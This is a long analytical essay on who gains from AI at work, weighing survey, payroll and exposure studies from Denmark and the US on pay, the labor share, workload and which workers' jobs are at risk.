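Before AI, this is 52 + 256 = 308. With AI, it is about 19 + 420 = 439. The first part falls by about 33, or almost two-thirds, but the second part, which was already much larger, rises by about 164.

These four workers could also produce a pattern like the one in the survey. Both analysts would probably tell Ipsos that AI will improve their jobs. The veteran picker would say it won't affect theirs, and the new picker might give either answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this possibility, warning that AI might increase demand for less skilled workers within an occupation while shifting demand between occupations in favor of the more skilled. They had no wage data to check this.

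The Argentine experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing people with different schooling, but it gave everyone the same office task, diagnosing a fall in sales, which employers seldom ask a picker to do. Participants also needed a personal computer, which may have excluded some of the people least likely to benefit.

AI can narrow the gap between occupations only if well-paid jobs get worse or people can move up into them. The first might happen if office workers turn out to face the greater risk of losing their jobs. Autor hopes for the second. Suppose AI made claims analysis easy enough for the new picker to learn, and the extra competition left newcomers to that job earning $45 and the veteran analyst $55. The two original analysts would still average $50, since one gained $5 and the other lost $5. The two original pickers would average $32.50, up from $18, so the gap between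 the pairs would fall from $32 to $17.50.

That result depends on someone hiring the picker as an analyst. The experiments show that AI can help less educated people do such work, but none tested whether employers would hire them for it.

The own-job question covers only a person's current job, so it doesn't measure a picker's hope of moving into office work either.

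## Who keeps the gains from AI at work

Groundwork, people who want wider access to AI, and people who hope it will spread expertise all assume that AI saves time for at least some workers, but they disagree about who benefits. Groundwork expects owners to keep most of the gains, as did the 51% of respondents who named owners and executives as the main winners. The other two groups expect workers who get more done to get better jobs or better pay. That requires employers to pass on the gains, which they often have no need to do.

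### Where a saved hour can go

Suppose a company processes claims for insurers and employs eight handlers. Each earns $30 an hour and processes 40 claims in an eight-hour day. Together they process 320 claims a day for $1,920 in wages, or $6 a claim. Then AI saves each handler an hour a day, so the same 320 claims take 56 hours of work instead of 64. The eight saved hours are worth $240 a day, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

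| What the company does | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone home an hour early on full pay | 320 claims, and pay works out at $34.29 an hour | Workers |
| Keeps the eight-hour day and still pays $6 a claim | 366 claims, and each handler earns $274 a day instead of $240 | Workers |
| Keeps hours and pay the same and takes on more claims | 366 claims at $5.25 each in wages | Owners, if insurers have more claims to send |
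| Employs seven handlers instead of eight | 320 claims for $1,680 in wages | Owners |
| Employs seven handlers and charges 75 cents less per claim | 320 claims, and the $240 goes to the insurers | Customers |

Most employers would do some mixture of these. Part of the $240 may also go to the company that supplies the AI, or be lost to time spent fixing its mistakes.

Competition limits how much the owners can keep. If no other company has the AI, this one can charge the old price and keep the savings. Once its rivals have it too, one of them will probably cut its price to win contracts, and the others will have to follow.

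The workers' share depends on what the company would lose by refusing them. A handler who could earn $33 an hour at a rival has a good case for a raise, and a union can make that case for all eight. But if AI makes the job easy enough to learn in a week, the company can replace anyone who asks. Two people who save the same hour can therefore gain very different amounts from it. Someone who settles difficult disputes can use the hour to settle more and is hard to replace, so they have much more bargaining power than someone who enters routine claims. Lower-paid workers are more often easy to replace, although a staff shortage can give them bargaining power too.

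### What happened to pay in Denmark

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' survey answers to official monthly records of their earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers, customer support specialists and office clerks.

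Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if it didn't. But they already had this advantage before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's pay changed after that date, a method called difference-in-differences. Users' pay grew no faster than non-users'. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either earnings or recorded hours.

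They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, or among those who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise. When the researchers asked users directly, 97.7% said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

A handler who got the full value of an hour saved each day in pay would earn 14% more, a rise this study would almost certainly have detected. But most users save far less than that. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the average saving at 3% of working time, a little over an hour a week. If a third of that reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by 1%, too little for the newer study to detect. For people who reported saving more than an hour a day, the lack of a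 raise is stronger evidence that the gains didn't reach pay, unless they overestimated their savings. Humlum and Vestergaard think some may have, but they also suggest that workers may accept the same pay in return for easier or more interesting work.

Most of the saved time went into more work. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (they could give more than one answer). That resembles the third row of the table, in which the owners gain. The study found that workers' pay didn't rise noticeably, but the Danish data on company finances ended in 2022, so it can't show whether the extra work raised profits, lowered prices, improved quality or achieved very little.

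Changing occupation is the only way AI may have raised some people's pay. After ChatGPT's release, chatbot users moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially into IT support and, less clearly, office clerk jobs. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. AI probably caused only part of this difference, because people often change jobs to earn more and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation. People may also use chatbots because they are new to a job, rather than having got the job with a chatbot's help. Still, this lends a little real-world support to Autor's hope that AI will help people move up into better work. The moves were too rare to affect users' average pay.

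The study provides little evidence about the class divide in the Groundwork survey. It splits its results by occupation but not by income, and all 11 occupations are office or professional jobs. Its pay data also stop in December 2024, before coding agents and similar tools were in wide use.

### Pay in the United States

No published US study appears to link individual workers' use of AI to their payroll records in this way. American researchers mostly compare industries or occupations by exposure, meaning the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up.

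Makridis and Johnston used records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries in different states that had employed different mixes of occupations before the pandemic, and so were more or less exposed to AI. By 2024, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure had about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger total wage bill. Wages normally make up about 60% of these industries' output, so workers' part of the gain was:

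0.60 × 4.8% ÷ 10% ≈ 0.29

Workers therefore got about 29 cents of each additional dollar, about half their usual 60 cents. The other 71 cents went to owners, though some of it has to cover equipment and business taxes. Makridis and Johnston say the industries' labor share fell by five percentage points as a result, but their figures imply a fall from 60% to about 57%.

Most of those 29 cents paid for additional workers. There were 3.9% more jobs and the wage bill was 4.8% larger, so average pay rose by only about 0.9%. Census data on individuals similarly showed hourly wages 1.0% to 1.1% higher by 2023–24. The increase was 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for everyone else. That would be $1,400 a year for a graduate earning $100,000 and about $180 for a non-graduate earning $40,000.

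These results come closer than any others to supporting both of Groundwork's claims, that owners gain more than workers and that better-off workers gain more than the rest. But they are based on what AI could do in an industry, not on whether anyone used it. The effects also began in 2021, when few workers had such tools. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early effects to products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Remote work is another possible explanation, because it spread at the same time and suits many of the same occupations. A 10% rise in output seems a lot to attribute only to the AI available from 2021 to 2024.

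The type of AI also mattered. Where AI helped people but still needed their judgment, employment rose by about 4% and wages also rose. Where it could work alone, employment hardly changed and total wages fell slightly. Equitable Growth, a research organization in Washington, finds that higher-paid occupations are more exposed to AI that assists people, and lower-paid occupations to AI that automates their tasks. If both findings are right, lower-paid workers are more likely to encounter the kind of AI that doesn't raise pay. That could widen the pay gap even if everyone had equal access to the tools.

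Other US studies disagree about wages. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to AI. But an occupation's average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise if employers hire fewer beginners. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records through June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. According to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, they concluded that employers were adjusting the number of people they employ, not cutting wages.

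Makridis and Johnston argue that the Danish study misses gains that spread through an industry, including to people who don't use AI. They also note that collective bargaining covers roughly 82% of workers in Denmark and about 12% in the United States, so Danish pay may respond more slowly. Slower pay adjustment can't be the full explanation, because most workers in the Danish study negotiate with their employer every year, and marketers and software developers, whose pay is more flexible, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

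The two studies agree that job mobility matters. In the US data, AI exposure raised employment only in states where people had often changed jobs before AI arrived, and it raised wages less in the other states. This is consistent with workers getting a share of the gains mainly when they can leave for a better job.

### The national labor share

National figures seem to support Groundwork. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay and benefits rose only 1.0% after inflation.

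AI is only one of many things that can lower the labor share, as its formula shows:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The labor share falls when productivity or prices grow faster than pay. AI that saves labor should raise productivity, but the share fell in the second quarter of 2026 mainly because prices rose. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in September show that businesses' hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.4%, productivity at 1.2% and prices at 7.4%. Without any productivity growth, the labor share would still have fallen about four-fifths as fast. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43%.

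Productivity has risen by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees part of the recent growth as a recovery from the slump that followed a surge of hiring in 2022.

AI could also lower the national labor share even if every insurer and retailer that uses it shares the benefits fairly with staff. Companies that sell chips and AI services can make very large profits with relatively few employees, so the labor share falls as they grow.

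The quarterly figures are also too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The bureau first put the second-quarter share at 52.8% but must since have raised it to at least 53.0%, because it now describes the third-quarter share as the lowest on record. Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter, also a record low at the time.

Even an accurate labor share can't show which workers gained or lost, because it is a single figure for the whole economy. Executives' salaries and bonuses count as labor income, although the survey grouped executives with owners. If companies raised executives' pay and cut cleaners' pay by the same total amount, the labor share would not change.

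### Time saved and time spent fixing

Estimates of how much time AI saves vary widely. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter of these workers saved less than an hour that week, 31% saved one to two hours, 15% saved three to four hours, and another 15% saved more. Workers surveyed for *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) said AI saved them 11 hours a week. Glean, which sells AI tools to employers, published that survey. Workers reported all of these figures themselves, and people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

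AI users in a spring 2026 survey by SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, estimated that AI saved them about six hours a week and that they spent about four hours fixing its output. SHRM split many of its results by job level, using "individual contributors" for employees who don't manage anyone.

| | Individual contributors | Managers | Directors and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week saved by AI | 4 | 7 | 9 |
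| Hours a week spent correcting AI output | 3 | – | 6 |
| Say the pace of work has increased | 50% at most | 59% | 75% |
| Say AI has raised performance expectations | 35% | 55% | 70% |

If people didn't subtract the time they spent on corrections when they estimated their savings, the net gain is about an hour a week for individual contributors and three for directors. Rounding alone could put the true figure for individual contributors anywhere between zero and two hours. Many of them may therefore have hardly any gain to share with an employer, which would help explain why pay hasn't changed.

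AI also creates work for people who save no time with it. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Across all 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

### Pressure to produce more

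Groundwork's Elizabeth Pancotti said workers report that AI is putting more pressure on productivity. SHRM's survey supports this much better than Groundwork's own survey does. In SHRM's survey, half of workers said AI had raised performance expectations, 54% said the pace of work had increased, and more than three in five said they had more work overall. SHRM seems to have asked these questions mainly of people who use AI, so the results don't cover workers such as a warehouse picker whose employer uses AI to set the pace.

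But directors were the most likely to report higher expectations, at twice the rate of individual contributors, and they also reported the largest time savings. This also fits poorly with the subtitle of Groundwork's brief, which puts the pressure on everyone else. Job level is only a rough guide to income, though, since individual contributors include well-paid engineers as well as receptionists.

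Entry-level and early-career workers were the most likely to feel pressure to use AI, at 45%. Feeling pressure to use AI is different from having to produce more, and 37% of those who felt such pressure said it came from themselves.

Direct measurements of workload are scarce. The Danish records show no change in hours, but official records can miss unpaid evening work and don't measure how hard people work. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that many employees are working harder because they spend more of their time on complex tasks, according to the university's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*. The finding didn't apply to workers who saw AI as a substitute for their own work.

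Workers may not want the shorter hours they do get. Among those who said their employer had restructured because of AI, 42% told SHRM that the restructuring involved reduced hours, which normally means less pay for someone on an hourly wage. Statistics would show a worker who loses a paid shift as working less, just like one who goes home early on full pay, but only the second has gained from AI.

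### Data that would settle the question

None of these studies of pay and workload reports its results by income. The Danish study divides workers by occupation, SHRM divides them by job level, and Makridis and Johnston divide them by education, age, race and sex. The Census Bureau's figures on time savings and the national labor share are averages.

An American version of the Danish study would be a good start. The Census Bureau already asks workers whether they use AI, and it holds earnings records that employers file with the states. Researchers could link the two and follow people who earned under $50,000 or over $100,000 before they started using AI. Most states' records don't include hours worked, so those would have to come from employers' payroll systems.

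The researchers would also need data on each company's revenue, prices and profits, which the Danish study lacked. Ideally, some companies would introduce AI in randomly chosen branches first.

The three views predict different results. If Groundwork is right, profits should rise in the branches with AI while most workers' pay stays flat, and any raises should go mainly to people who were already well paid. If the main problem is access, lower-paid workers who get useful tools and training should gain about as much, in percentage terms, as higher-paid ones. If AI narrows differences between workers, beginners and less educated staff should get the largest raises, in some cases by moving into jobs they could not have done before.

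## Whose jobs AI puts at risk

In the Groundwork survey, 10% of lower-paid workers expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of "high-wage workers", though a gap that small could be due to chance. Measures of exposure to AI usually show the opposite pattern, with office work ranked highest and much low-paid manual work near the bottom.

Lower-paid workers may have misjudged the risk, or exposure to AI may be a poor predictor of who loses a job. Both are probably partly true.

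### How researchers calculate exposure

Most measures of exposure to AI start with O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes what people do in each occupation. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), a San Francisco Fed research brief, uses a typical measure. O*NET rates the importance of 41 work activities in each occupation. The brief uses these ratings in a four-step calculation.

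1. Researchers sort the activities by how likely generative AI is to help with them or take them over. Getting information, scheduling and administrative work are in the "high" group.
2. For each occupation, they average the importance ratings within the high, medium and low groups.
3. They work out how much the high group matters relative to the others.
4. They rank all occupations and call the top quarter "highly exposed".

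A simple way to do the third step is:

exposure score = high average ÷ (high average + medium average + low average)

Here is how it might work for an office clerk and a roofer, with made-up ratings.

| Average importance, from 0 to 7 | Office clerk | Roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Activities AI is very likely to help with or take over | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Activities in the medium group | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Activities AI is unlikely to affect | 1.5 | 5.0 |
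| Exposure score | 50% | 20% |

The clerk's score is the same whether AI drafts letters for the clerk to check or writes and sends them on its own. Even if AI only drafts the letters, the office may need fewer clerks unless it finds more work for them, like the company with eight claims handlers.

The sorting in the first step also depends on what researchers thought AI could do when they made it in 2023. Kneebone and Holmes deliberately left out AI agents and robots. Agents would make the clerk more exposed, and good enough robots would do the same for the roofer. The high group also includes "controlling machines and processes", which looks odd in a measure of chatbots and similar tools because it describes a lot of factory work.

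Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, tried to measure the risk of replacement more closely in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Their measure, "observed exposure", combines what AI could do with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to work tasks that people have automated. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, with 75% of their tasks covered, followed by customer service representatives and data entry workers, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, had essentially no exposure.

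People used AI for far less than it could do. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory affect 94% of the work, but actual use covered only 33%. The usage figure leaves out what workers do with other companies' AI.

*Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's short summary of Massenkoff and McCrory's paper, notes that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were more likely to be older, female, well educated and well paid. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among these workers.

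### Lower-income workers in exposed jobs

Kneebone and Holmes define a lower-income household as one with less than 80% of the median income for its area and size. About 49 million people, or 28% of everyone who worked in 2023, lived in such a household. Six million of them were in highly exposed occupations.

Twelve percent of lower-income workers had a job exposed to AI. The brief's figures imply that 19% of all other workers did.

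Half of these six million worked in office and administrative support, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers. The most common jobs were secretaries and administrative assistants, receptionists, and office clerks. Cashiers and retail salespeople were also among the most common. Customer service representatives were not, even though they far outnumber receptionists nationally, so they probably fall just below the top quarter on this measure. Massenkoff and McCrory rank them second for exposure. Someone who answers phones for $17 an hour could therefore count as highly exposed on one measure but not on another.

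The workers in these exposed jobs had median earnings of $28,000 a year, compared with $23,000 for lower-income workers in general, and 62% were women. Some of the people Kneebone and Holmes consulted worried that AI would erode some of the better-paid jobs lower-income workers can get.

The 2025 consultations with 57 employers, training organizations and others also found some early effects on employment. Some organizations had cut positions because of AI, and others were delaying hiring to see whether their current staff could manage by using AI. But several businesses had adopted AI because they couldn't fill vacancies, so nobody lost a job in those cases. The group was small and not randomly selected, so it can't show which response is most common.

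About 12% of lower-income workers and 19% of higher-income workers are in highly exposed occupations. In the Groundwork survey, which defines income differently, 10% of lower-paid workers expect AI to replace them, compared with about 5% of better-paid workers. Most well-paid people in exposed jobs must therefore expect to keep them. Nothing published shows whether the 10% are mainly clerical workers. If they are, their fears are consistent with exposure measures and with the earlier finding that lower-paid occupations are more exposed to AI that automates tasks than to AI that assists people.

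### The missing white-collar jobs

Office employment is faring worst, as it would be if exposure to AI alone determined who lost work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

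The researchers concluded that employers had never hired these missing workers, rather than laying them off. They cautioned that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation back RAISE US, though AI companies have no obvious reason to want AI blamed for lost jobs.

The caution is worth taking seriously because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, and few companies could have reorganized around it by then. Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (February 2026) dated the decline earlier, to late 2022, and listed overhiring and streamlining as causes alongside automation.

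The 1.5 million figure, unlike the fall of 700,000, also depends on a trend line that extends growth between 2005 and 2019 to the present. Baby boomers have since retired in large numbers and immigration has fallen, so the economy would probably have added fewer jobs than the trend line implies even without AI.

Evidence on entry-level jobs points more specifically to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share had barely changed.

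These figures are weak evidence about pay. "White-collar" here probably means a group of industries, because the total of about 32 million jobs is close to what finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services employ together. Those industries include many cleaners, security guards and temps who work for contractors, but exclude hospital secretaries and school clerks. Some of the missing white-collar jobs may therefore have been low-paid, and some clerical losses may be in the other column.

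Still, the recent job market has been better for people without degrees than the Groundwork survey might suggest. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal story headlined "Americans Without College Degrees Are Having One of the Best Job Markets in Years".

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the payroll study that found employers adjusting headcounts more than wages, also has the most detailed evidence on whose jobs have gone. Its August 2026 update uses ADP records on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, with occupations sorted into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

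Overall, they found no sign of mass displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were very different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

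Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same two exposed groups grew by about 10%.

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed ones. The decline in employment was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, at about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automated use. Where people use AI to help with their work, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 seemed to benefit most. That is what one would expect if "exposed" covers both jobs that AI takes over and jobs that it improves.

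Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. Differences in education are the main reason for doubt. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall was 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it could be zero.

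The market for young graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that college teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

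The published results don't sort jobs by pay. The sample is also poorly suited to studying the lowest-paid workers, because it has no part-timers, few workers from very small businesses, and too few from shops, hotels and restaurants.

The clearest figures by pay level are forecasts. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. About 60% of the growth could be in the best-paid 40%.

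If that is right, lower-paid workers are right to think they are at greater risk, and much of the risk is in office work, though mostly in badly paid office jobs. However, the forecast covers other kinds of automation and long-running economic trends as well as AI, and it is very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 16 million.

### How fear of obsolescence has changed

Even before ChatGPT, low-income workers were more likely than workers overall to expect machines to do their jobs. According to Pew Research Center's *The future of work in the automated workplace* (2019), 36% of workers thought robots or computers would definitely or probably do their type of work within 30 years. The figure was 52% for those with family incomes under $30,000, 47% for those with a high school education or less, and 27% for college graduates.

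This belief was reasonable at the time because the machines people knew best were industrial robots and self-service checkouts. Some of the lower-paid workers who told Ipsos that AI would replace them may have held this belief for years.

Graduates have since become much more worried that technology will make their jobs obsolete. The share who worry about this rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, after ChatGPT arrived. It rose again this year, and Saad found that 25% of graduates were worried, compared with 29% of workers without a degree. Gallup has asked workers about this since 2017, and 27% said they were worried in August 2026, about twice the original 13%. Workers' concern about ordinary layoffs and pay cuts barely changed over the past year, so the latest increase seems to be about technology in particular.

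Age now makes much more difference than education. Thirty-four percent of workers under 45 were worried, compared with 19% of older workers. In 2017 and 2018, the two age groups were about equally worried. The change broadly fits the payroll data, but most workers under 45 are well past the age at which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a problem. Younger workers also have more working years left in which technology could threaten their jobs.

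The most recent split by income appears to be from August 2023. *Replaced by a Machine?*, from America's New Majority Project, cites Gallup figures showing that 27% of workers with household incomes under $100,000 were worried, compared with 17% of those at or above that level. Gallup reported that worry had risen more in the lower-income group since 2021. The income gap could since have widened, or mostly closed as the education gap did in the early 2020s. A new split would help show whether the gap in the Groundwork survey, 10% against 5%, is real.

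### Why lower-paid workers might still be right to worry

Lower-paid workers could reasonably worry more than higher-paid workers about losing their jobs to AI, even if the risk were the same, because the loss might hurt them more. But that wouldn't justify their answers to Ipsos, which asked only what people expected to happen. Gallup's question about worry covers both how likely a loss is and how bad it would be.

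Kneebone and Holmes, drawing on their earlier research, say workers in lower-income households have the fewest resources to cope with losing a job or earnings. They don't give figures for savings. For example, someone earning $28,000 a year would lose $14,000 in pay over six months without work, and if unemployment benefits replaced half of that, the household would still be $7,000 short. Self-employed people usually don't qualify for those benefits, and they make up about 12% of lower-income workers in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 9% of all workers in such jobs.

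For some people, six months is a realistic length for a job search. In August 2026, unemployed people had been out of work for an average of more than six months, the longest average since early 2022, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Long spells pull the average up, and many people find work much sooner. Employers are laying off few people but also hiring few, so anyone who loses a job has trouble finding another.

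It is less clear that lower-paid workers have more trouble finding work. San Francisco Fed researchers found that the recovery was no longer reaching people with little experience or few proven skills, whom employers would normally be hiring by this stage. But they also found that college graduates between 25 and 54, who usually get back to work fastest, were struggling to find jobs. The researchers weren't sure why, and AI was only one of several possible causes.

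Lower-paid workers face particular obstacles. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and that only one in seven workers who need to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining. Participants in the San Francisco Fed's discussions pointed out that many lower-income people get online mainly through a phone, which makes some ordinary work tasks harder. People at every roundtable also worried about older workers, who are more common in exposed jobs and may find it harder to learn new tools.

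The most direct way AI could harm people whose tasks it can't do is by displacing office workers who then compete for their jobs. If a laid-off analyst takes a receptionist's job, and the receptionist then applies to a warehouse, a picker may face more competition and lower pay. According to Autor, something similar happened when computers took over routine office and factory work. Participants in the San Francisco Fed's discussions also raised the possibility that better-paid workers would move into lower-paid jobs.

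There is little sign so far that newcomers are crowding other people out of less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often people switched between more and less exposed occupations. That measure would miss a graduate who starts out in a restaurant because no office is hiring, and young people's employment in less exposed occupations did grow by about 10%. But if these young workers were crowding other people out, older workers' employment in those occupations should have suffered, and it grew too.

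The numbers are also still manageable. If 700,000 people had moved from white-collar work into the rest of the economy since April 2023, they would have filled about one in six of the 4.4 million jobs added there. Even 1.5 million people, equal to the whole shortfall, would have filled only about one in three. Competition for jobs would become a much bigger problem if hiring elsewhere also stopped. Hourly pay grew by only 3.1% in the year to August 2026, the slowest since 2021, which suggests that workers generally already have less bargaining power.

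### Black workers' greater fear of replacement

In the survey, 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected AI to replace their job. This gap is probably too wide to be due to chance.

Exposure to AI doesn't explain the difference in worry between racial groups. Kneebone and Holmes found that lower-income workers in highly exposed jobs were more likely to be white or Asian than lower-income workers overall, and earlier research had found the same pattern across all incomes. If worry followed exposure, white workers would be the more worried group.

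Income can't fully explain the gap between Black and white workers either. Even if every Black worker were lower-paid and every white worker higher-paid, the survey's income figures would imply rates of 10% and 5%, a smaller gap than the survey found. The two groups' actual incomes differ far less than that, so income probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The type of exposed job may matter more. Black workers hold a larger share of customer service jobs than of jobs overall, and customer service ranks near the top when researchers count tasks that people already automate. Black workers are also overrepresented among drivers, who could be replaced by self-driving vehicles but are mostly excluded from measures based on chatbots. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it with the survey's data.

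A general distrust of technology is a less likely reason. In Pew's 2019 report, Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to think that automation had helped workers. They were also more likely to expect workers to have more job security by 2050 (24%, compared with 9% of white adults). Those questions were about workers in general, and opinions may have changed a great deal since.

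Black workers' experience of the job market may also explain the difference. Black unemployment has usually been about twice as high as white unemployment, so Black workers have more reason to expect to be among the first to lose their jobs when an employer cuts staff, whatever the cause. Ipsos asked employed respondents what kind of job they have. If Black workers are still much more likely to expect replacement than white workers in the same kind of job, the reason probably has more to do with how they expect employers to treat them than with what AI can do.
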